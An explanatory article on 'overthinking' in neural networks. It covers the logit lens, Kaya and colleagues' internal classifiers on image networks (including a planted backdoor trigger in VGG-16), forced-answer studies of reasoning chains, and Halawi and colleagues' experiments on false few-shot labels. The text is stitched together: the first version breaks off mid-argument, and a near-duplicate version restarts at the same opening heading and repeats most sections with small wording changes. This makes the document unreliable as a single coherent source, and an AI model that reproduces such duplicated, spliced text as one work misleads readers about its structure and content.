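# Overthinking across the layers of language models: how later layers lose correct answers

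## What it means for a network to be right before its last layer

Overthinking occurs when a neural network reaches a correct prediction before its last layer, and the remaining layers either waste computation or make the output wrong. The term comes from work on image classifiers. Researchers later applied it to large language models, which compute a probability for every possible next piece of a text. Partway through its layers, such a model sometimes favours the right answer but then outputs a wrong one.

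A short program gives a concrete case. It sets `a` to 3 and `b` to 4, replaces the pair (a, b) with (b, a + 1) four times, and returns `a`. By hand, the pair goes to (4, 4), (4, 5), (5, 5) and (5, 6), so the right output is 5. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing to Resolution*, gave 24,300 short programs of this general kind to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an openly available code model with 28 layers, each time with a prompt that breaks off exactly where the answer digit belongs. In some of the runs the correct digit leads at a middle layer, another digit passes it near the top, and the model prints the other digit. For the program above the other digit might be 6, the last value of `b`. (The 6 is only an illustration. The pattern comes from the measurements.)

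Chen and colleagues examined 84 runs that had failed in this way and ended in a wrong digit. In 82 of them, they found a layer from which the wrong digit stays ahead of the right one all the way to the output. The median is layer 22, with layers numbered 0 to 27. Sixty-five of the 82 reversals fall in the last six layers, 25 of them at layer 22 alone. Because the researchers selected only failed runs, these counts show where the reversal happens but not how often.

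### The parts of a transformer

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer. Text enters it as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. In the models that Chen and colleagues tested, every digit is one token. The model keeps a vector, a list of up to a few thousand numbers, for each token position, and each layer updates these vectors. The vector at a position after layer $\ell$ is that position's hidden state, written $h^{\ell}$. Each position can use information from everything to its left, so the last position can use information from the whole program. The model turns the last position's final hidden state into a prediction, so that position is also the natural place to look for the answer at earlier layers.

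A layer does its work through two kinds of block. The attention block consists of a number of attention heads. Each head assigns weights to the positions it can draw on and carries a weighted mixture of information from them to the current one. A head might, for instance, bring the starting value of `b` to the place where the answer is due. The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, a small network of its own) works on one position at a time and computes something new from what is already there. Both blocks add their output to the running vector:

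$$h^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}$$

Here $a^{\ell}$ is the contribution of attention at layer $\ell$ and $m^{\ell}$ is that of the MLP. The running sum is called the residual stream. Each layer adds to this sum rather than replacing it, so "overwrite" and "destroy", words often used for what later layers do to a right answer, should be taken loosely. A late layer can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its opposite, or it can leave the contribution in place and add something larger in favour of a different answer, and the printed output is the same either way.

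At the top of the stack the model normalises the last hidden state, which roughly means rescaling it to a standard size, and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$ that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The results are the logits, one score per token. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The exponential makes every value positive and the division makes them sum to one. Chen and colleagues always took the most probable token as the model's answer. One complete run from the input to these probabilities is a forward pass.

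### Reading a middle layer

Nothing in the arithmetic of that final step requires the last layer's vector. One can take the hidden state from layer 10 or layer 18, apply the same normalisation and the same output matrix, and see which token comes out on top. This is the logit lens:

$$p^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h^{\ell})\big)$$

with LN for the model's final normalisation. At the last layer the formula returns the model's real output. Lower down, it returns the output the model would give if the layers above were missing. The method involves no training, and that is its attraction, because any answer it turns up has come through the model's own output step and not through some classifier that a researcher added. It has a chance of working because all layers add to one running sum, so a direction in the vector that stands for "5" at the top tends to stand for something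 similar a few layers down. How far down this holds varies between models, and a layer that looks like nonsense through the lens may still contain the answer in another form.

This worked example for the program above uses invented numbers. Suppose the only candidate answers are 5 (correct), 6 and 4, and we read four of the 28 layers.

| Layer | Logit of 5 | Logit of 6 | Logit of 4 | Probability of 5 | Probability of 6 | Probability of 4 | Leader |
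|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 4 |
| 18 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 5 |
| 22 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 6 |
| 27 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 6 |

The row for layer 18 comes from dividing each of $e^{3.0} \approx 20.1$, $e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$ and $e^{1.0} \approx 2.7$ by their sum, 27.3. The correct answer gets 20.1/27.3, or 0.74.

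At layer 8 the three candidates are close together, so the digit 4's lead means little. By layer 18 the right answer is well ahead. It then loses the lead even though its own logit keeps rising, from 3.0 to 3.2 to 4.0, because the logit of 6 grows faster, by 4.5 between layers 18 and 27. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, and a final lead of 2.0 makes the wrong digit $e^{2.0}$, or about 7.4, times as probable as the right one. The right answer's probability can therefore fall from 0.74 to 0.12 while its logit increases. In some real runs the correct logit may well drop instead, and a probability curve alone doesn't show which of the two happened.

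The quantity to follow is therefore the wrong logit minus the right one. In the table it rises from −1.5 at layer 18 to +0.4 at layer 22 and +2.0 at layer 27. Chen and colleagues call the point after which it stays positive the decisive crossover. Requiring it to stay positive is sensible because two close candidates can swap places several times across the layers.

### The original definition

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019) introduced the layer-based definition of overthinking in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, a study of image classifiers. They took the word from human psychology. A person who reasons elaborately when a simple rule would do is slow, and sometimes fixes on an irrelevant detail and gets the answer wrong.

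Kaya and colleagues studied convolutional networks, in which each layer slides small filters over the previous layer's output. That output changes shape from layer to layer, so the final classifier doesn't fit onto a middle layer and there is no direct equivalent of the logit lens. They instead attached their own internal classifiers after the six layers closest to 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 per cent of the network's total computation. Each internal classifier shrinks the layer's output by pooling, which merges neighbouring values, then applies one fully connected layer that yields a probability for every class. They kept the classifiers this simple so that they would reveal the network's progress while adding little of their own.

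For a network that was already trained, Kaya and colleagues froze all the original weights and trained only the internal classifiers, for 25 passes through the training images. Freezing the weights leaves the network's own predictions unchanged. They also trained networks from scratch together with their internal classifiers. This makes the internal predictions more accurate but produces a different network, so findings about its middle layers may not hold for the original.

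Write $y$ for the correct label of an image, $\hat{y}_i$ for the prediction of the $i$-th internal classifier and $\hat{y}_{final}$ for the network's output. The network overthinks on that image if $\hat{y}_i = y$ for at least one $i$. By this definition a network can overthink and still be right, and usually does. Kaya and colleagues speak of the wasteful effect of overthinking when the layers after a correct internal prediction bring no benefit, so that the computation was unnecessary. They speak of the destructive effect when the correct prediction turns into an error:

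$$\hat{y}_i = y \neq \hat{y}_{final}$$

The wasteful effect uses extra time and electricity. The effect that has interested language model researchers is the destructive one, in which later layers turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

Their main case is VGG-16, a standard image classifier, on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The network gets 59 per cent of the test images right. With frozen weights and six internal classifiers attached, 24 per cent of the images are already correct at the first internal classifier, and a further 15, 14, 6, 8 and 4 per cent become correct for the first time at the later ones. That makes 71 per cent of images on which the network overthinks. Of the 41 per cent that it finally gets wrong, 16 points had been right at some internal classifier. The rest follows by subtraction:

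| | Final output right | Final output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right at some internal classifier | 55% | 16% |
| Right at no internal classifier | 4% | 25% |

Only 4 per cent of the images needed the full depth of the network to be classified correctly. Four times as many, 16 per cent, were classified correctly earlier in the network but wrongly at the end.

We can estimate the size of both effects from these rates. Suppose every image could leave the network at the first internal classifier that gets it right. The 24 per cent that leave at the first classifier would each use 0.15 of the computation of a full run, the next 15 per cent would use 0.30, and so on, with the remaining 29 per cent using a full run. The average is about 0.57 of a full run, which matches the 43 per cent saving that Kaya and colleagues report. Accuracy would rise from 59 per cent to 75 per cent, a figure they call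 the cumulative accuracy, which counts an image as correct if any of the seven predictions (six internal, one final) is correct. No one could build a system that does this, because leaving at the first correct prediction requires knowing the correct answer. Practical rules for early exit, which means taking the prediction from a layer before the last, have to guess whether a prediction is correct from signs such as confidence.

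Across four network designs, the gap between cumulative and ordinary accuracy was 4 points on CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes), 13 points on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) and 14 points on Tiny ImageNet. The destructive effect is therefore larger on harder tasks when measured in points, but smaller as a share of all errors. The networks misclassify only 6 to 9 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, so 4 points is about half of their errors there, while 14 points is about a third of their errors on Tiny ImageNet. The paper's headline figure, that the destructive effect occurs in up to half of misclassifications, matches the result on CIFAR-10, the easiest of the three tasks.

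Kaya and colleagues found 46 Tiny ImageNet images that only the first internal classifier got right. One shows a partly peeled banana, which the full network classified as ice cream. They used a method that highlights the regions of an image with the most influence on a prediction. The highlighted region followed the general shape of the banana for the first internal classifier, and fine details such as the exposed tip for the final classifier. They hypothesize that later layers make the classification worse by picking up detail that is real but irrelevant. This is plausible, but the evidence is a selection of images, and they didn't test whether removing the tip of the banana would change the answer.

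In another experiment, the cause is known because the experimenters planted it. Their VGG-16 network had a backdoor, a hidden rule learned during training to answer "dog" whenever a small white square appears in the bottom right corner of the image. On CIFAR-10 images with the square, the fourth internal classifier is right 87 per cent of the time, the fifth 76 per cent, the sixth 38 per cent, and the final output 12 per cent. The planted rule takes effect in the last part of the network, but the definition alone doesn't distinguish this case from the banana example.

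The early correct predictions in destructive cases also tend to be weak. The internal classifiers gave them an average confidence of about 0.3, against about 0.6 for other correct predictions. Many of these images were never securely classified, which is one more reason to treat the 75 per cent as a ceiling. Kaya and colleagues also used the disagreement between layers to detect errors. They add up how far the final probabilities lie from those of each internal classifier, then standardise the total to get a confusion score. For VGG-16, the score averages −0.29 for correct outputs and 0.71 for wrong ones. Of the network's 4,135 errors, 228 have a lower confusion score than the average correct prediction, while 980 have a higher final confidence than the average correct prediction. Disagreement between layers is therefore a fairly good warning of an error, and computing it doesn't require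 the right answer.

Overthinking has little to do with overfitting, though the two are easy to confuse. An overfitted network has learned accidents of its training data, so it does much better on those data than on new data. Overthinking concerns a single input, on which an earlier layer is right and the last layer is wrong. A network could do equally well on training images and new ones and still lose correct answers near its last layer. Techniques such as dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduce overfitting, but Kaya and colleagues knew of no general remedy for overthinking.

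### What the definition leaves out

A definition this simple was a good start, since it can be applied to any network with classifiers attached. But it is coarse.

A network counts as right before its last layer if any earlier prediction is correct, even by luck. With 200 classes, a random guess is rarely right, but an internal classifier choosing between two or three plausible classes will pick the correct one fairly often, and six such classifiers provide six chances. Checking more layers therefore finds more overthinking. The problem is worse for a task with ten possible answers and a prediction read from each of 28 layers.

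The wasteful category has a similar weakness. If an image is classified correctly at the first internal classifier, incorrectly at the third and correctly again at the end, the definition counts it as overthinking and treats the later layers as redundant, although they corrected an error. The 55 per cent in the table above includes an unknown number of such cases.

The definition also doesn't distinguish between causes. The banana and the white square both satisfy $\hat{y}_i = y \neq \hat{y}_{final}$, though detail perhaps distracted the network in the first case and sabotage caused the error in the second. In a language model, the same pattern could come from something misleading in the prompt, a step of arithmetic that a late layer gets wrong, or something else. Two tasks could therefore show the same rate of destructive errors for unrelated reasons, and a remedy for one might not help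 the other.

The gap that matters most for language models, I think most researchers would agree, is harder to see.

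## What it means for a network to be right before its last layer

A neural network overthinks when it reaches a correct prediction before its last layer and the remaining layers either waste computation or make the output wrong. The term comes from work on image classifiers. Researchers later applied it to large language models, which take in a text and compute a probability for every possible next piece of it. These models pass their input through a stack of layers, and sometimes the state partway through favours the right answer but the final output is wrong.

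A short program gives a concrete case. It sets `a` to 3 and `b` to 4, replaces the pair (a, b) with (b, a + 1) four times, and returns `a`. By hand, the pair goes to (4, 4), (4, 5), (5, 5) and (5, 6), so the right output is 5. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing to Resolution*, gave 24,300 short programs to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an openly available code model with 28 layers, each time with a prompt that breaks off exactly where the answer digit belongs. In some of the runs the correct digit leads at a middle layer, another digit passes it near the top, and the model prints the other digit. For the program above the other digit might be 6, the last value of `b`. (The 6 is only an illustration. The pattern comes from the measurements.)

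Chen and colleagues examined 84 runs that had failed in this way and ended in a wrong digit. In 82 of them, they found a layer from which the wrong digit stays ahead of the right one all the way to the output. The median is layer 22, with layers numbered 0 to 27. Sixty-five of the 82 reversals fall in the last six layers, including 25 at layer 22. Because the researchers picked these runs for having failed, the counts show where the reversal happens but not how often.

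### The parts of a transformer

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. It takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. In the models Chen and colleagues tested, every digit is one token. The model keeps a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, for each token position, and each layer updates these vectors. The vector at a position after layer $\ell$ is that position's hidden state, written $h^{\ell}$. Each position can use information from everything to its left, so the last position can use information from the whole program. The model makes its prediction from the last position's hidden state after the last layer, so the last position is also the natural place to look for the answer at earlier layers.

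A layer does its work through two kinds of block. The attention block consists of a number of attention heads. Each head assigns weights to the positions it can draw on and carries a weighted mixture of information from them to the current one. A head might, for instance, bring the starting value of `b` to the place where the answer is due. The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, a small network of its own) works on one position at a time and computes something new from what is already there. Both blocks add their output to the running vector:

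$$h^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}$$

Here $a^{\ell}$ is the contribution of attention at layer $\ell$, $m^{\ell}$ is that of the MLP, and the running sum is the residual stream. Because each layer adds to this sum, the words "overwrite" and "destroy", often used for how later layers lose a right answer, are only loosely accurate. A late layer can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its opposite, or leave it in place and add a larger one in favour of a different answer, and the printed output is the same in both cases.

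At the top of the stack the model normalises the last hidden state, which roughly means rescaling it to a standard size, and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_U$ that has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The results are the logits, one score per token. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The exponential makes every value positive and the division makes them sum to one. Chen and colleagues always took the most probable token as the model's answer. One complete run from the input to these probabilities is a forward pass.

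### Reading a middle layer

Nothing in the arithmetic of that final step requires the last layer's vector. One can take the hidden state from layer 10 or layer 18, apply the same normalisation and the same output matrix, and see which token comes out on top. This is the logit lens:

$$p^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h^{\ell})\big)$$

with LN for the model's final normalisation. At the last layer the formula returns the model's real output. Lower down, it returns the output the model would give if the layers above were missing. The method involves no training, and that is its attraction, because any answer it turns up has come through the model's own output step and not through a classifier that a researcher added. It has a chance of working because all layers add to one running sum, so a direction in the vector that stands for "5" at the top tends to stand for something similar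 a few layers down. How far down this holds varies between models, and a layer that looks like nonsense through the lens may still contain the answer in another form.

The numbers in this worked example for the program above are invented. In this example, the only possible answers are 5 (correct), 6 and 4, and we take readings at four of the 28 layers.

| Layer | Logit of 5 | Logit of 6 | Logit of 4 | Probability of 5 | Probability of 6 | Probability of 4 | Leader |
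|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 4 |
| 18 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 5 |
| 22 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 6 |
| 27 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 6 |

The row for layer 18 comes from dividing each of $e^{3.0} \approx 20.1$, $e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$ and $e^{1.0} \approx 2.7$ by their sum, 27.3. The correct answer gets 20.1/27.3, or 0.74.

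At layer 8 the three candidates are close together, so the digit 4's lead means little. By layer 18 the right answer is well ahead. It then loses the lead even though its logit keeps rising, from 3.0 to 3.2 to 4.0. The logit of 6 grows faster, by 4.5 between layers 18 and 27, compared with 1.0 for the right answer. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, and a lead of 2.0 at the end makes the wrong digit $e^{2.0}$, or about 7.4, times as probable as the right one. The right answer's probability can therefore fall from 0.74 to 0.12 while its logit increases. In some real runs the correct logit may well drop instead, and you can't tell which happened from the probability curve alone.

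The quantity to follow is therefore the wrong answer's logit minus the right answer's. In the table, it rises from −1.5 at layer 18 to +0.4 at layer 22 and +2.0 at layer 27. Chen and colleagues call the point after which it stays positive the decisive crossover. Requiring it to stay positive is sensible because two close candidates can swap places several times from layer to layer.

### The original definition

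The layer-based definition of overthinking comes from Kaya, Hong and Dumitras's *Shallow-Deep Networks* (2019), a study of image classifiers. They took the word from human psychology. A person who uses elaborate reasoning when a simple rule would do is slow, and occasionally gets the answer wrong by focusing on an irrelevant detail.

Kaya and colleagues studied convolutional networks, in which each layer slides small filters over the output of the one before. The output changes shape along the way, so the final classifier doesn't generally fit onto a middle layer and there is no direct equivalent of the logit lens. Instead, they attached an internal classifier after each of the six layers closest to 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 per cent of the way through the network's total computation. Each internal classifier shrinks the layer's output by pooling, which merges neighbouring values, then applies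 one fully connected layer that yields a probability for every class. They deliberately kept these classifiers simple, to reveal the network's progress without contributing much to it.

Kaya and colleagues froze all the original weights of an existing network and trained only the internal classifiers, for 25 passes through the training images. Freezing the weights leaves the network's own predictions unchanged. They also trained networks from scratch together with their internal classifiers. This makes the internal predictions more accurate, but it produces a different network, so findings about its middle layers may not hold for the original.

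Write $y$ for the correct label of an image, $\hat{y}_i$ for the prediction of the $i$-th internal classifier and $\hat{y}_{final}$ for the network's output. The network overthinks on that image if $\hat{y}_i = y$ for at least one $i$. By this definition a network can overthink and still be right, and usually it is. Kaya and colleagues speak of the wasteful effect when the layers after a correct internal prediction bring no benefit, so that the computation was unnecessary. They speak of the destructive effect when the correct prediction turns into an error:

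$$\hat{y}_i = y \neq \hat{y}_{final}$$

Their main case is VGG-16, a standard image classifier, on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The network gets 59 per cent of the test images right. With frozen weights and six internal classifiers attached, 24 per cent of the images are already correct at the first internal classifier, and a further 15, 14, 6, 8 and 4 per cent become correct for the first time at the later ones. That makes 71 per cent of images on which the network overthinks. Of the 41 per cent that it finally gets wrong, 16 points had been right at some internal classifier. The rest follows by subtraction:

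| | Final output right | Final output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right at some internal classifier | 55% | 16% |
| Right at no internal classifier | 4% | 25% |

Only 4 per cent of the images needed the network's full depth to be classified correctly. Four times as many were classified correctly at an earlier layer but wrongly at the end. The sixth internal classifier alone was slightly more accurate than the complete network (59.3 against 58.6 per cent), though VGG-16 was the only one of four frozen networks where this happened.

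We can calculate the size of both effects from these rates. Suppose every image could leave the network at the first correct internal classifier. The 24 per cent that leave at the first classifier would each use 0.15 of the computation of a full run, the next 15 per cent would use 0.30, and so on, with the remaining 29 per cent using a full run. The average is about 0.57 of a full run, which is the 43 per cent saving that Kaya and colleagues report. Accuracy would rise from 59 to 75 per cent. They call the 75 per cent the cumulative accuracy, which counts an image as correct if any of the seven predictions (six internal, one final) is correct. No one could build such a system, because leaving at the first correct prediction requires knowing the correct answer. Practical rules for early exit, which means taking the prediction from a layer before the last, must estimate whether a prediction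 is correct from signs such as confidence.

The gap between cumulative and ordinary accuracy was 4 points on CIFAR-10 (ten classes of small pictures), 13 points on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) and 14 points on Tiny ImageNet. The destructive effect is therefore larger in points on harder tasks, but it accounts for a smaller share of errors. The four networks misclassify only 6 to 9 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, so 4 points is about half of their errors, compared with about a third on Tiny ImageNet. The paper's headline figure, that the destructive effect occurs in up to half of misclassifications, reflects the easiest task, where the gap in points is smallest.

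Kaya and colleagues hypothesize that later layers can make a classification worse by picking up detail that is real but irrelevant. They found 46 Tiny ImageNet images that only the first internal classifier got right, including one of a banana with its top exposed, which the full network classifies as ice cream. They then used a method that highlights the regions of an image that most influence a prediction. The highlighted region follows the general shape of the banana for the first internal classifier, but falls on fine details such as the exposed top for the final one. The hypothesis is plausible, but it rests on a selection of pictures. A firmer test would be to cover the top of the banana and see whether the answer changes.

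Another of their experiments used a VGG-16 network with a backdoor, a rule deliberately planted during training to make the network answer "dog" whenever a small white square appears in the bottom right corner of an image. The cause of the errors is therefore known. On CIFAR-10 images with the square, the fourth internal classifier is still right 87 per cent of the time, but accuracy drops to 76 per cent at the fifth, 38 at the sixth, and 12 at the final output. The planted rule takes effect in the last part of the network, and an observer using only the definition could not tell this case from the banana example.

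The early correct predictions in destructive cases also tend to be weak. The internal classifiers gave them an average confidence of about 0.3, against about 0.6 for other correct predictions. For many of these images the network never had a secure classification to lose, which is one more reason to treat the 75 per cent as a ceiling. Kaya and colleagues also measured the disagreement between layers. Their confusion score adds up the distances between the final probabilities and those of each internal classifier, then standardises the total. For the VGG-16 network, it averages −0.29 for correct outputs and 0.71 for wrong ones. Of the network's 4,135 errors, 228 have a lower confusion score than the average correct prediction, while 980 have a higher final confidence than the average correct prediction. Disagreement between layers is therefore a fairly good warning of an error, and computing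 it doesn't require the right answer.

Overthinking differs from overfitting. A network overthinks an input when an earlier layer has the correct answer but the last layer gets it wrong. Overfitting is a fault of the trained network as a whole, which has learned accidental patterns in its training data and so does much better on those data than on new data. A network could do equally well on old and new images and still lose correct answers in its later layers. Techniques such as dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduce overfitting, but Kaya and colleagues knew of no general remedy for overthinking.

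### What the definition leaves out

This simple definition was a good start because it fits any network with classifiers attached, but it is coarse, since one correct prediction at any layer satisfies it, even a lucky one. With 200 classes, a blind guess is rarely right, but an internal classifier that has narrowed the choice to two or three plausible classes will pick the correct one fairly often, and six such classifiers have six chances. Checking more layers therefore tends to find more overthinking. The problem is worse for a task with ten possible answers and a reading at each of 28 layers.

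The wasteful category has a similar weakness. Suppose the first internal classifier labels an image correctly, the third labels it incorrectly, and the final output is correct again. The definition counts this as overthinking and the later layers as redundant, even though they corrected an error. The 55 per cent in the table above may include any number of such cases.

Destructive errors can have different causes. The banana and the white square both satisfy $\hat{y}_i = y \neq \hat{y}_{final}$, but the first is perhaps a distraction by detail, while the second is sabotage. In a language model, the same pattern could come from false examples in the prompt, an arithmetic step that goes wrong in a late layer, or something else. Two tasks could therefore show the same rate of destructive errors for unrelated reasons, and a remedy for one might not help with the other.

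The most important gap for language models, though a less obvious one, is between the information an internal classifier can recover and the information the network's own later layers can use. The classifier has its own weights, trained to find the label, so its success shows only that the layer's output contains enough information for that classifier to recover the label. Whether later layers could have used that information remains open, so "the network had the answer and lost it" claims much more than the measurement supports. Chen and colleagues present one of their categories of failure as a refinement of overthinking, and much of the refinement is a test of whether later layers could use the information. They also divide up the runs that never meet this condition, which the original definition leaves in a single group, like the 25 per cent of images that VGG-16 did not classify correctly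 at any layer.

### Overthinking in written reasoning

"Overthinking" has a second, probably more familiar meaning. Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and they often continue well after they could have stopped. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists overthinking among these models' failures and uses the term for redundant reasoning chains that degrade performance. This meaning refers to excess text rather than to what happens across layers.

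The resemblance is close all the same, and Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, draw almost the same distinction as Kaya and colleagues did. They cut a finished chain of reasoning into steps at its line breaks. After each step they append a fixed phrase that forces the model to answer on the spot, and they note the first step at which the forced answer is correct. If the final answer is correct too, everything after that step is verbose overthinking, which parallels the wasteful effect. If the final answer is wrong, it is harmful overthinking, the parallel of the destructive effect. Most of their experiments use models that reason about images, but they also tested two models on text alone, with GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and AIME2025 (competition mathematics). All figures are percentages of questions:

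| Model and test | Correct without reasoning | Correct with full reasoning | Correct if stopped at first correct step | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3, AIME2025 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 | 33.3 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 | 20.3 |
| InternS1, AIME2025 | 11.1 | 38.9 | 72.2 | 33.3 |

The last column is the difference between the two before it, just as VGG-16's 75 per cent is 59 plus 16. The large gain from perfect stopping is therefore not a separate finding, and some of it may likewise come from lucky answers. GPQA offers four options per question, and Qwen3's chains there average 125 steps, so an answer that drifts among the options will probably pass through the right one. Caldarella and colleagues reply that, in their image tests, harmful overthinking was more common on questions with free-form answers (a rate of 0.24)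 than on multiple choice (0.11), the opposite of what accidental hits should produce. This is evidence against luck as the whole explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the GPQA figure is luck.

They also tried a rule that stops the chain once the answer has stayed the same for a set number of steps. With the threshold at five steps, the average chain shrank from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but harmful overthinking rose from 10.1 to 18.4 per cent. With the threshold at two, the chain shrank to 5.1 steps and the harmful rate was 14.1 per cent, still above the original rate. The rule therefore reduced wasted steps without preventing harm.

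The two kinds of overthinking are similar but happen in different parts of the process. A model makes a separate forward pass for every token it writes, and each token becomes input for later passes. A chain of reasoning can therefore go wrong because one line builds on a mistake in the line before it, even if nothing goes wrong between the layers of any single pass. The survey by Hu and colleagues also gives evidence that the two are separate. Reasoning models use about as much of their depth as the base models they come from, and their gains come from longer text, not from deeper computation per token. From here on, "overthinking" refers to the layers of a single forward pass, and to the destructive effect unless the wasteful one is named.

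## How false examples in a prompt turn a right answer wrong

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which researchers call few-shot learning. A model shown a dozen film reviews, each followed by "Positive" or "Negative", will usually label a new review correctly without further training. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models examples with wrong labels and read off their predictions at each layer. The middle layers were often more accurate than the last one, and the researchers called this overthinking, a term they borrowed from Kaya and colleagues.

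They conjectured that a model that answers wrongly after wrong examples may still compute the right answer somewhere and then reproduce the pattern in the prompt. Their reason was that models classify many texts well with no examples. If the conjecture is right, it should be possible to read the right answer from a layer before the last one, and some component in the later layers should cause the change to a wrong answer.

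### Permuted labels and calibrated accuracy

The experiments cover 14 text classification datasets on sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase, topic, and inference (whether one sentence follows from another). The researchers added a toy dataset, Unnatural, in which the model sorts words into plant/vegetable, sport and animal. They tested 11 models: GPT2-XL, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, four sizes of Pythia, Llama2-7B, and instruction-tuned versions of the first three. These models date from 2019 to 2023 and the largest has 20 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to newer models.

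In the main condition, permuted labels, the researchers gave every class the label of another class. In one prompt every plant might be labelled "sport", every sport "animal" and every animal "plant/vegetable", so the mistakes are consistent. In two milder conditions, they either gave each example a random label or mixed correct examples with permuted ones. For each model and dataset they sampled 1,000 prompts and varied the number of examples from 0 to 40 (20 for GPT2-XL, which accepts less text).

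Halawi and colleagues use calibrated accuracy because models often favour one label whatever the input. On MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs that do or don't mean the same, "True" tends to get a higher probability than "False" for both kinds of pair, so plain accuracy would mostly reflect this bias. In a two-class task, calibrated accuracy counts an answer as right if the correct label's probability is above that label's median over the dataset. If the median probability of "True" is 0.70, for example, a pair with 0.78 counts as "True" and a pair with 0.62 as "False", although the model would output "True" for both. With four classes, the correct label's probability must be in the top quarter of its values over the dataset.

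Calibrated accuracy measures whether the model ranks inputs in the right order, which isn't quite the same as whether it outputs the right answer. The researchers also ran GPT-J without calibration. Accuracy at the early layers became noisier and was sometimes only at the baseline, but overthinking still appeared on most datasets.

With 40 examples, GPT-J's calibrated accuracy is 0.28 lower under permuted labels than under correct ones, 0.15 lower under random labels and 0.12 lower under half-correct labels. A model could lose accuracy because it copies the wrong labels or because contradictory text disrupts its predictions. To test for copying, the researchers counted how often GPT-J chose the label that the permutation assigns to the query's class, using the nine datasets with more than two classes. This rate doubled as the number of examples rose from 0 to 40, so the errors move towards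 the label in the examples.

### Where the gap opens

The logit lens shows at which layer this happens. In the early layers, accuracy is about the same under correct and incorrect examples. After a certain layer, it keeps improving under correct examples but declines under incorrect ones. Halawi and colleagues call this the critical layer and locate it where the gap in accuracy first reaches half its final size. For GPT-J, which has 28 layers, it lies between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. For Pythia-6.9B it is around layer 9, and for Llama2-7B between 13 and 17. Within one model, accuracy diverges at almost the same depth for hate speech and topic classification, which suggests a common mechanism.

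This notion of overthinking is looser than Kaya and colleagues' because it compares average accuracies, while theirs is defined for single images. Under permuted labels, GPT-J's accuracy is 47.7 per cent at layer 16 and 37.4 per cent at the final layer. The answers to at least 10 in every 100 queries must have changed from right to wrong between those layers, and more if the later layers also corrected some wrong answers.

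In the same averages, accuracy at layer 16 is already 16.3 points lower with permuted labels than with correct ones (47.7 against 64.0). By the last layer the gap is 28.1 points (37.4 against 65.5). More than half of the final gap is therefore present by layer 16. The later layers add almost 12 points, nearly all of it by lowering accuracy under false examples. "From the middle onwards" would describe GPT-J more accurately than Halawi and colleagues' statement that harmful imitation appears only late in the computation.

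Stopping early helps most models on most tasks. The researchers compared early exit with the full model on 16 tasks with permuted labels, two of them toy tasks. Early exit does better on 15 tasks for GPT-J, read at layer 16, and on all 16 for Llama2-7B, read at layer 19. For the other nine models, the number is between 11 and 14. The exit layer ranges from 5 for Pythia-6.9B to 36 for GPT2-XL. If the researchers picked these layers from the same accuracy curves, the counts slightly overstate the benefit of stopping early. The effect also depends on the prompt format. The researchers tried 15 formats with GPT-J on SST-2, a set of film reviews. Under false examples, accuracy rose and then fell across the layers in ten formats, four showed no such pattern, and one gave poor results even with correct examples.

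### Late attention, late MLPs and one exception

To find the component responsible, Halawi and colleagues switched off parts of the late layers by setting their outputs to zero. They did this after layer 16 in GPT-J, 30 in GPT2-XL and 32 in GPT-NeoX. The figures are average calibrated accuracies in per cent, with standard errors of about 1.5 points.

| Model and labels | Full model | Without late attention heads | Without late MLPs | Without late layers |
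|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, permuted | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT-J, correct | 65.5 | 64.5 | 65.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT2-XL, permuted | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| GPT2-XL, correct | 54.2 | 54.1 | 52.5 | 53.7 |
| GPT-NeoX, permuted | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |
| GPT-NeoX, correct | 61.7 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 62.2 |

Removing GPT-J's late attention heads raises its accuracy under permuted labels by ten points, as much as removing the late layers entirely. Removing the late MLPs raises it by only about half a point. GPT2-XL shows a weaker version of this pattern.

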